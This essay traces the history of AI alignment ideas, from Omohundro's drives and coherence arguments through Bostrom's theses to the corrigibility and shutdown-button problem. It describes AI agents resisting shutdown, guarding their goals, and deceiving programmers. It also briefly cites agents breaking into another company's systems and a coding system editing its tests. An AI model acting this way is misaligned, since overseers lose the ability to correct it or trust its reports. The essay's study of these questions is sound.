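The first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI were mostly thinking of a machine that could rewrite its own program. Nobody could learn much about such a machine from its plan library, because the machine might soon replace it. These writers instead described the machine in terms of its goals, which they expected to survive the rewriting.

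Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and published *Creating Friendly AI* through the institute in 2001. By "Friendly AI" he meant an AI that reliably acts for people's benefit. Friendliness would be its "supergoal", which it values for its own sake. Even improving its own program would be a "subgoal", which it values only as far as it expects this to serve the supergoal. This is already close to utility theory, since a subgoal's worth depends on the value of what it leads to and on how likely it is to lead there.

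Yudkowsky also wanted to keep human psychology out of the subject. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) quotes one of Yudkowsky's later illustrations. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently assumed that anything intelligent would find her attractive, and forgot that a giant insect has its own evolutionary history. Someone who talks about a machine's desires can easily make the same mistake. These writers saw an advantage in treating a goal as only a ranking of outcomes, because that brings in less of human nature.

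### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the utility function central in "The Basic AI Drives", a paper he presented in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of that presentation, calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement, whether its builders start from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. His example was a robot that only wants to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he argued, it will try to:

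- understand and improve its own hardware and software, since a better algorithm helps in every later game;
- work out exactly what its goals are and store them as a utility function;
- remove irrationalities from its choices;
- protect its utility function from change, because a robot with other goals would play less chess;
- prevent anyone from turning it off, because it plays no chess when it is off;
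- acquire space, time, energy and matter, which are useful for almost any goal.

Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player without resisting being switched off. This doesn't refute Omohundro, who was discussing systems that can reason about how their actions affect the world and themselves. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, which don't include its power supply. Skill at a goal is therefore not enough to produce the drives. The system must also represent the world in which the switch exists and have goals that depend on what happens there.

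Omohundro was careful about how a designer specifies a chess robot's goal. The robot might have a register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can increase that number without playing chess. If the function concerns games actually won, changing the register adds no utility.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

For his claim that machines will end up with utility functions, Omohundro relied on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, from their work on game theory in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability. There are four conditions:

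- **Completeness.** For any lotteries *X* and *Y*, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it also prefers a chance *p* of *X* to the same chance of *Y* when the remaining probability goes to the same *Z* in both cases.
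- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some gamble between *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, this is

EU = *p*₁*U*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*U*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙU*(*xₙ*).

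Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates expected value with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The expected payment is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility uses utilities instead of pounds because people care about things other than money, and because a second £10 may matter less to them than the first.

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences, not its internal workings. Omohundro's first statement of the result is consistent with this, since he says the agent behaves "as if" it maximizes expected utility. A few minutes later he says that the machine must represent the function explicitly and guard it. The theorem doesn't support that step, which is an early case of mistranslation from economics into AI. Omohundro had a separate reason for it: a machine about to rewrite itself should clearly write down the goals the new version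 is supposed to have. That is plausible engineering advice, but it doesn't establish that machines would follow it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong analysis of his paper, also objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI would be driven to become an expected utility maximizer.

### Two money pumps

Omohundro connected the theorem to machines by arguing that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. He imagined a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller starts in Memphis with $100 and will pay $1 for any move to a preferred city.

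| Move | Money left |
|---|---|
| Memphis to Chicago | $99 |
| Chicago to New York | $98 |
| New York to Memphis | $97 |

After 33 rounds the traveller is back in Memphis with $1. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because they would require *U*(Memphis) > *U*(New York) > *U*(Chicago) > *U*(Memphis).

The cities example supports only the rule against circular preferences, so the part of the theorem about probabilities needs a second money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, but prefers a coin toss for Paris or nothing to a coin toss for Rome or nothing. This violates independence. The agent holds a ticket for the Rome toss and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for a ticket for the Paris toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets no holiday. If it lands heads, the agent wins the Paris holiday and pays the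 dealer another $1 to change it to Rome. Either way, the agent ends up with what the original ticket would have given it, minus $1 or $2. An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first, so philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight.

Omohundro thought that markets and evolution remove only those irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving machine could inspect itself and remove the rest in advance. Yudkowsky developed the idea in later essays, and alignment researchers came to call it the coherence argument:

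1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, the agent is open to exploitation, meaning that it will sometimes give up things it values for nothing in return.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not be open to exploitation.
3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

Bostrom doubted this kind of reasoning as early as 2012. He gave the example of an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, so that a clever bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. If the agent doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or doesn't bet, it loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro had allowed for this in part, since he expected a machine to remove irrationalities only when doing so didn't take too many resources. The second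 premise is therefore a matter of degree. People will work hard to make AI systems competent, which includes not wasting resources in obvious ways, but this gives no reason to expect a machine that no series of trades could exploit.

### The egg and the album

The first premise survived longer without much scrutiny. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examined the theorems alignment writers had cited for it and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. The bookmaker arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns policies that do worse than an alternative in some situation and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro proposed to derive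 the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness.

Completeness requires more than being able to choose between any two options. It also rules out one of the two ways of having no preference between them. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same number, the egg with a dollar would have to get a higher number than the album.

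There is a money pump for such a person too. She starts with the egg and $1. She has no preference between that and the album, so she may swap. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may swap again, which leaves her a dollar poorer. Her preferences allow both trades but don't require either. To prevent this loss, Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After trading the egg and $1 for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, since she didn't prefer the egg to the album. It protects her from every pump of this kind, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows which trades are coming and can think them through.

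It works much like one of Bratman's intentions, because an earlier decision rules out an option that her preferences alone would allow. Philosophers of action had discussed this role of past decisions since the 1980s, and it was a philosopher who pointed out on the alignment forums that a machine's past decisions could play the same role. Thornley posted the essay there as EJT during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and later used preferential gaps in a proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown.

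Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and that an English summary can't be expected to list them all. He offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving between any two situations. If no round trip leaves it with a net loss, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed, but answered that this only rules out circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximizes utility. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether anybody had made a serious error. Thornley's position seems stronger, because a reader of the usual summaries would not have guessed that completeness was an extra assumption, and the conclusion fails without it.

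### A machine that won't take the risk

Adam Bales, an Oxford philosopher, objected to continuity. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, though he doesn't argue the point at length. But he reports that nobody has found one for continuity.

A hospital robot could violate continuity in a way that many people would approve of. Let *A* be a fast delivery, *B* a delivery on the normal schedule, and *C* an injured patient. The robot prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, and it will not accept any chance of *C*, however small, to get *A* instead of *B*. Give these outcomes the utilities 10, 9 and −1,000. The gamble beats *B* as soon as

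10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 9,

which happens when *p* is above 1,009/1,010. A robot with this utility function takes the fast route once the risk of injury is below about one in a thousand. Making *C* worse lowers the threshold but never removes it, so no utility function represents the robot that always refuses.

Someone can still make money from the cautious robot. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of *C*, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, or a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The robot gets a smaller risk for each penny, so it doesn't suffer the guaranteed loss that the coherence argument relies on. One could strengthen the second premise to claim that advanced AI will also avoid quasi-exploitation, but Bales is sceptical, and it isn't obvious that a competent designer would want it to.

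### Any behaviour maximizes something

Alignment writers wanted to conclude that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, and from there that they will seek power or resist correction. In 2018, Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour fits some utility function. He argued that it would therefore not matter much if advanced AI did maximize expected utility. Five years later, Thornley and Bales denied that advanced AI must maximize expected utility.

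Let *h* be a complete history of what a system observes and does. Set *U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the system's program would choose at that point, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise. The system always scores 1, the highest possible score, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer by this standard. So is the traveller who spent $99 going round in circles, if *U* gives 1 to exactly that trip. The money pump is a loss only if we assume that being in Memphis at the start and being in Memphis at the end are the same outcome.

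*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts the logic but adds that a utility function is worth using only when it predicts behaviour more briefly than a plain description would. The function for the twitching robot is as long as a list of its twitches, while one for a good chess player is short because "it tries to win" covers thousands of positions. This is very close to Dennett's intentional stance, with a utility function in place of beliefs and desires. It is a reasonable test for goal-directedness, but passing it depends on how a system behaves, and the theorem does not guarantee that advanced systems will pass.

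Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued for a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A system that cares about some outcomes, and notices that its habits make them less likely, has a reason to change those habits. Many such changes would make it more goal-directed over time. This pressure acts only on systems that care about outcomes, so the twitching robot, which cares about none, has no reason to change.

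Other defenders argue that training should weed out whatever makes a system go in circles, because developers score AI systems on results and a system that goes in circles scores poorly. Shah accepts that there are plausible arguments of this sort, and by 2023 his position was that someone has to give one, because coherence alone isn't enough. Such an argument rests on an empirical claim about how people build AI systems, not on a theorem. The claim is fairly convincing for systems trained heavily on whether they complete long tasks.

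### Bostrom on intelligence and final goals

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *The Superintelligent Will* for an academic journal. Most later arguments about AI risk start from its two theses, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a final goal as one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent axes along which possible agents can vary, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed small exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also said that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that giving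 a machine a particular goal might be very hard in practice.

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and therefore want it. Bostrom's first answer comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If so, no discovery about what is good will by itself change what a machine pursues. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gave three ways for orthogonality to be true without it:

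- Some beliefs may motivate, but the machine may have a standing desire strong enough to override them.
- A machine could be as intelligent as you like and never acquire the beliefs that motivate.
- The machine's design may be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, and it may still pursue a goal very effectively.

In the third case, Bostrom says that "optimization process" might be a more neutral name for the system. Davidson would have had no clear way to classify this case, since he took an action to be something explained by a belief and a pro-attitude. Bostrom wanted to predict the system's effects on the world, and whether it acts in Davidson's sense makes no difference to that prediction.

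Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he avoided "rationality" because philosophers often mean more by it. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom took no side, since the man may still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent. Likewise, there might be moral truths that motivate every fully rational being, but a machine might be superintelligent without being fully rational in that sense. So a philosopher who argues against orthogonality on the grounds that reason itself favours some ends is disputing a claim about rationality that Bostrom didn't make.

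Bostrom's definition makes the thesis easier to defend but weaker. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version. He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, and that people who could build human-level AI could build it with a very broad range of goals. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong shows which goals a given training method is likely to produce, which is what a developer would most want to know.

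### Do different goals need the same means?

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives. It holds that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

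Bostrom, who was trained in philosophy, disliked the word "drive" and caught the confusion it could cause before it spread very far. Omohundro had defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, but most readers take a drive to be an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. Bostrom remarked that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though most people file one because it saves them trouble with almost everything else they want.

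He also allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, much as Omohundro's agent might give itself a taste for revenge to deter attackers. An agent that faces strong competitors may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis. He separates the claim that certain means are useful for most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue them. To test the first, he imagines choosing an agent's desires at random and asks which choices then become more likely than chance. He found a bias towards choices that keep options open. Suppose one door leads to outcome *a*, and another leads to a room where the agent can pick *b* or *c*. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it takes the second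 door two times out of three. Gallow also found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had predicted. He did not find a bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that his results support the expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that nobody will pick an AI system's desires at random. Developers want systems that finish long and difficult projects, and money, computing power and continued operation are useful for most of those. This reply has some force. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fit it, since they treated access to another company's computers as a means to finish an evaluation. But the reply changes the argument, because it depends on knowing roughly what a superintelligence's final goals will be, and Bostrom wanted to predict its behaviour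 while knowing almost nothing about them.

### What a ranking of outcomes leaves out

Bostrom considers a machine whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making and counting them, it is 99.9% sure that there are 32 good ones. If success is worth 1, its expected utility is 0.999. A second count would raise this to 0.9999 and a third to 0.99999. If counting doesn't reduce its utility and it has nothing better to do, it goes on counting and acquires more resources to count with. A designer could make it stop after the second count by subtracting 0.0005 from its utility for each extra count, but would have to think of doing so. Rao and Georgeff's delivery robot would stop without such a penalty, because its intention to deliver the samples ends once it believes that they have arrived.

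A utility function also doesn't specify how an agent plans to get what it wants. If the coding system that edited its tests gives the same utility to "tests pass, developer misled" and "tests pass, developer informed", then it doesn't value misleading the developer for its own sake. It might still have planned to mislead the developer to get the code accepted, or it might merely have expected the developer to be misled. People would judge these intentions differently, but the utilities can be identical because the difference is in the system's plan.

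The early alignment writers had some reason not to worry about plans. Bratman argued that agents need plans partly because deliberation takes time. That reason weakens as a machine gets faster, and the writers were imagining machines much faster than any person. Even a fast machine has to stop deliberating at some point, though. One could treat its plans as a way of getting high expected utility with less deliberation, and Bratman's theory and utility theory would then describe the same system at two levels. Bostrom's argument did not require the level of plans, and his paper does not use Bratman's account of intention.

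No one had a machine whose plans they could examine, either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, explains in a note that by an advanced AI's goal system it means a future design in which a utility function assigns value to states of affairs, not the reinforcement learners of the day, which might seize control of their own reward. Discussing that machine's intentions as Rao and Georgeff discussed those of an air-traffic program would have required a design to describe. With a utility function, researchers could write down a goal, ask which actions would best achieve it, and get an answer that didn't depend on the hardware, the programming language, or whether the machine had a mind.

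## The dispute over reading academic philosophy, 2008–2014

In 2008 Yudkowsky was publishing essays about minds, words and ethics on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and philosophers kept telling him that he was ignoring their work. He replied in "Against Modal Logics" that philosophers might ask questions close to his own, but that he could make almost no use of their answers because nobody could write a program from them.

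Modal logic is the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily". Suppose someone asks what it means that Ann, who took a cab, could have taken the bus. A philosopher may answer that she takes the bus in at least one realizable world. Yudkowsky called this kind of answer a "bounce". The puzzle about "could" is now hidden in the word "realizable", and the symbols of modal logic only make the answer look exact.

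Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what program would lead someone to think in terms of "could." A program choosing between a cab and a bus has to label both as reachable and work out where each leads before it can pick one. Until it finishes comparing them, its calculations leave both options open, even if its code already determines which it will pick. On this account, someone who says "Ann could have taken the bus" is reporting such a label, and people get confused about free will when they mistake the label for a feature of the world.

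One commenter thought Yudkowsky was blaming modal logic for failing at something it was never meant to do, and compared modal logic to the axioms of probability. Those axioms can be used to work out what follows if a die lands on six one time in six, but not to establish that it does. The objection seems right, but Yudkowsky's complaint still applies to philosophers who offer the logic as an explanation.

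His broader complaint was that philosophy moved too slowly. "Philosophy doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments," he wrote, whereas he needed to settle a question, build the answer into a machine and then find out whether he was right, when a mistake could be fatal. His example was the debate over zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, which he thought philosophers should have settled long ago. He made exceptions for a few people, including Dennett, Parfit and Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who had turned to philosophy.

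Another commenter answered that philosophers at least give one another a common vocabulary for arguing, even when they can't agree on an answer. Yudkowsky made some use of that vocabulary, often checking the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the standard arguments when he needed to explain something.

### Muehlhauser's case for Quine

Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no collection of the kind of philosophy he wanted. Luke Muehlhauser, who had spent thousands of hours reading philosophy and later ran Yudkowsky's institute, objected in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) that hundreds of academics were producing that kind of philosophy, following the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine.

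Quine held that philosophy is continuous with science and that the theory of knowledge belongs to psychology. He denied that philosophers have any special source of insight, dismissed endless arguments over vague words, and rejected libertarian free will, the view that free choices are not the product of ordinary causes. Writers on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had since founded, held much the same views. Muehlhauser granted that most philosophers still worked differently, by proposing a definition and testing it against intuitions about cases. In Plato's *Republic*, for instance, Socrates rejects a definition of justice because it would require returning weapons to a man who has gone mad.

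Yudkowsky didn't dispute most of the resemblance, but he thought it unimportant. He had rejected libertarian free will at about fourteen, and he wanted to find the algorithm that makes people believe in it. He also judged essays largely by whether they helped to build a Friendly AI or permanently removed a confusion. Muehlhauser seemed to him to be sorting the same essays by the positions they implied in famous debates, and he took this as a sign that philosophers worked differently from him.

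He also denied having learned his positions from philosophers. In an interview with the mathematician John Baez, he had described his views on ethics with academic terms such as "moral functionalism". In the comments on *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, he said that he had invented the positions himself when his theory of Friendly AI needed them, and had then searched online for the nearest philosophical equivalent. He wrote that some wheels are "cheaper to reinvent than to look up and then modify", and that the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purpose. He had said it was reasonable to ignore the field, so it was fair for a commenter to ask which versions he had studied and what was wrong with them.

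Muehlhauser also posted a list of about twenty useful contributions from philosophy, and Yudkowsky answered many of them. These five bear most closely on AI:

| Contribution | Muehlhauser's case for it | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman on intention | A major inspiration for belief-desire-intention programs | Perhaps only a label for work AI researchers had already done |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Useful in many contexts | He had read about it early and couldn't recall using it |
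| Functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do | The philosophy of mind most natural to AI | Obvious to many programmers |
| Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission | Could help to constrain early autonomous machines | Useless for AI |
| Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation | Drew on earlier philosophy | An AI researcher solved what philosophers had not |

Yudkowsky was wrong about Bratman, having relied on a brief mention in an AI textbook. Bratman had helped design a robot's reasoning in 1988, and the designers of the later programs took their conditions on intention from him. Yudkowsky was also too hard on philosophers of causation. One commenter pointed out that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had developed the counterfactual approach, and another that Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon, had done work very similar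 to Pearl's at the same time.

Yudkowsky credited the logician Alfred Tarski to mathematics, Pearl to AI, and Bostrom to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. A commenter accused him of "drawing lines around what you don't like" and calling whatever fell inside them philosophy. The accusation has some force, because if a philosopher's useful work always counts as something else, no example could show that philosophy is useful. But Muehlhauser, for his part, defined philosophy broadly enough to count Pearl, a computer scientist, as one of its successes.

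In practice, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky held similar views. Muehlhauser added a note to his post advising most people to study statistics, AI and cognitive science instead of reading Quine. Later that month he published "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline", which said his view of philosophy's value was probably closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of many LessWrong readers. He wrote that too many philosophers trusted their intuitions without asking how the brain produces them. He also wrote that journals favoured established debates, so a philosopher could more easily publish on a well-worn puzzle about knowledge than on how a machine might keep its utility function through millions of changes to its own program.

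Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did differ over terminology. Muehlhauser regretted that Yudkowsky had spread his ideas over hundreds of blog posts in an "idiosyncratic style and vocabulary". He said that nearly all of LessWrong's special terms had standard equivalents elsewhere, and that writers should use the standard term or explain what was wrong with it before introducing another. A writer can follow this advice without thinking well of philosophy, since it mainly saves readers from learning a second set of terms.

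### Isolation, reinvention and new ideas

A commenter signing as "djc" defended the separation, arguing that philosophy sometimes advances when people work in relative isolation and pursue the consequences of their assumptions without stopping to argue about them. Isolation, djc wrote, "usually leads to mistakes and reinventions, but it also leads to new ideas", and engaging with everyone else too early can reduce all three.

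Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, attributes the remark, probably correctly, to the philosopher of mind David Chalmers. In a 2017 Reddit question session, *I'm David Chalmers, philosopher interested in consciousness, technology, and many other things*, Chalmers argued under his own name that subcommunities with distinctive assumptions help philosophy to progress.

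djc and Chalmers compared LessWrong with the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s. The positivists tried to reduce philosophical problems to questions about experience, and LessWrong's writers to questions about algorithms. Chalmers thought the positivists had oversimplified and left the deepest problems unsolved, but had still done important philosophy. Reason rejects the comparison on language, because Yudkowsky argued at length against the positivists' view of words and definitions.

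In 2020, Reason had offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents for ideas that Yudkowsky presented as his own. Some of this search was unnecessary for the essays on language, where Yudkowsky cites the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Critics could also point to Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things we call by one name, such as games, may share only overlapping resemblances. But one of Yudkowsky's techniques, "tabooing" a word, appeared several years before Chalmers published a nearly identical method in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). Under this technique, two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent would have to continue without the word "agent". If one then says that the thermostat responds to its surroundings and the other that it doesn't act for reasons, they may find that they agree.

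Reason did not settle how much was reinvention, and suggested a proper survey would take years. It is also hard to tell whether someone reached an idea independently. One of Muehlhauser's readers observed that philosophers like Quine became common only after Quine, and that people pick up ideas without remembering where they got them. Another said he had reached many of the same conclusions as a child, from popular science and science fiction. Yudkowsky may well have done the same, but popular writers also get their ideas from other people.

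Yudkowsky's strongest claim to originality at the time was in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an excellent predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take the thousand dollars beside it. Many philosophers recommend taking both, because your choice can't change a prediction that has already been made. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends choosing as if you were settling the result of a calculation that the predictor has also carried out. You then leave the thousand dollars, and a predictor who foresaw this will have put the million in the box. The problem resembles Kavka's toxin puzzle, over which Bratman and McClennen disagreed, because in both cases the money depends on someone predicting a later choice or detecting the intention to make it.

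On LessWrong, djc reported sending Yudkowsky's paper on the theory to five of the world's leading decision theorists. None of those who replied had grasped the main idea, which djc blamed on the paper's lack of clarity. Six years later, Chalmers was still disappointed that nobody had stated the theory rigorously. Isolation may have helped Yudkowsky find the idea, but it left him without a way to present it that the people best placed to judge it could understand.

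### Chalmers and the academic side

Most academic philosophers had paid little attention to Yudkowsky's subject. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the argument should greatly interest philosophers but reported that it did not. Most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by Yudkowsky's institute. Chalmers guessed that academics had been put off because the idea seemed speculative, and he called their resistance a shame. The exceptions he noted included Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organized symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000.

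Chalmers wrote partly to bring the subject to academics' attention. He referred them to *Creating Friendly AI* on how to constrain a machine's values, and said it covered most of the issues in much more depth than he did. Muehlhauser thought Chalmers had made a better organized case for the intelligence explosion than anyone at the institute had. Yudkowsky replied that most of what he and Hanson had debated in 2008 didn't fit Chalmers's scheme, and that the paper showed how much one had to simplify to publish in the mainstream. Both may be right, since newcomers need a simpler argument than people who have debated the subject for years.

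The paper did find readers. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) replied to a symposium of 26 contributions, not all of them by philosophers.

Chalmers described the minds of future machines in terms close to those of the alignment writers. He assumed that AI systems would have goals, desires and preferences, called all three "values", and admitted that this might be anthropomorphic. A designer could control the values of a system that follows decision theory by choosing its utility function, but could only influence those of a system that learns, for instance by rewarding certain actions so that the system became disposed to take them. This broad use of "values" was convenient for asking what a machine might bring about, but it did not treat intention separately.

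Chalmers did notice that discussions of AI using this vocabulary tended to assume, as Hume did, that a system's goals are independent of its reasoning. He leaned towards Hume, but thought it far from obvious that every AI system would work this way, or that people do. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, and if intelligence goes along with that kind of rationality, then an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Bostrom answered part of this two years later by arguing that intelligence and final goals could vary independently even if Hume was wrong. Without examining a particular system, neither philosopher could settle whether its goals were independent of its reasoning.

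### What the dispute can explain about agency

The dispute came too late to be the origin of alignment's terms. Yudkowsky was writing about supergoals in 2001, and Omohundro had made the utility function central by early 2008. The later arguments are at most evidence of an existing habit. Yudkowsky said that he worked out a position first and looked for its philosophical name afterwards, which makes it easier to see how an unfamiliar vocabulary could develop around him.

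That habit can't explain why the vocabulary came from utility theory, since economists and philosophers already shared that theory. Reading more philosophy didn't necessarily lead people to other terms, either. Bostrom had trained as a philosopher and Chalmers was one of the best-known philosophers of mind, yet both discussed future machines mainly in terms of goals, values and utility functions. They were asking what a very powerful machine would bring about, and this probably influenced their choice of words more than any opinion of philosophy did. Differences in publishing and funding may also have mattered, but most of the evidence comes from later years.

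The participants mostly argued about free will, ethics, consciousness and method. Intention came up as one item on Muehlhauser's list, but neither he nor Yudkowsky discussed how Bratman's theory could be applied to machines. Yudkowsky might have dismissed Cohen and Levesque's version because they wrote it in a modal logic with belief and goal as basic symbols. Rao and Georgeff's design would have been harder to dismiss on those grounds, since a working program is at least the kind of answer he was asking philosophers for.

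## Corrigibility and accepting correction, from 2015

Rao and Georgeff's single-minded robot kept delivering blood samples after the doctor cancelled the test. In October 2014 Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released a paper on the general problem of building a system that lets people correct it. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), presents corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. Philosophers later took up the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list it among the parts of AI safety where philosophers have contributed the most or could contribute the most.

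### A reason to guard the off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from Omohundro's argument that an agent maximizing a utility function *U* usually has a reason to prevent both shutdown and changes to its goal. Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't remove this reason, because the agent judges the proposed change by *U*, and by that standard the change is a loss. The agent may even have a reason to hide from its programmers that its goal differs from the one they intended.

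A corrigible agent, by contrast, meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues reject two obvious remedies. The first is to penalize deception, but the agent would still have an incentive to mislead people and would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second is to leave the agent uncertain about what to value. An agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction and learn what satisfies them may discover that drugs do, and then resist anyone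 who tries to stop it from drugging people. It would resist because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether satisfaction is the right thing to maximize.

### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues study a simplified version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. One utility function, *U*ₙ, scores its normal work, and another, *U*ₛ, scores shutting down. The simplest design uses *U*ₛ after a press and *U*ₙ otherwise.

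An example with invented numbers shows why this is delicate. A delivery is worth 10 to a robot, and if the robot doesn't interfere, there is a 40% chance that someone will press the button. The robot can block the button completely, or raise the chance of a press to 90% by misbehaving. Either action reduces the delivery's value from 10 to 9.

| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Robot's choice |
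|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 9 | 3.6 | Block |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 14.4 | Provoke |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Leave alone |

With these numbers, any shutdown value between 7.5 and 10.2 gives the robot no reason to interfere with the button, and the range narrows as interfering gets easier. The range also shifts when the value of the delivery changes. If the delivery becomes worth 20 and shutdown is still worth 10, the robot expects 16 from leaving the button alone and 19 from blocking it.

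Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the value automatically. It adds a correction *f* to the score after a press, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

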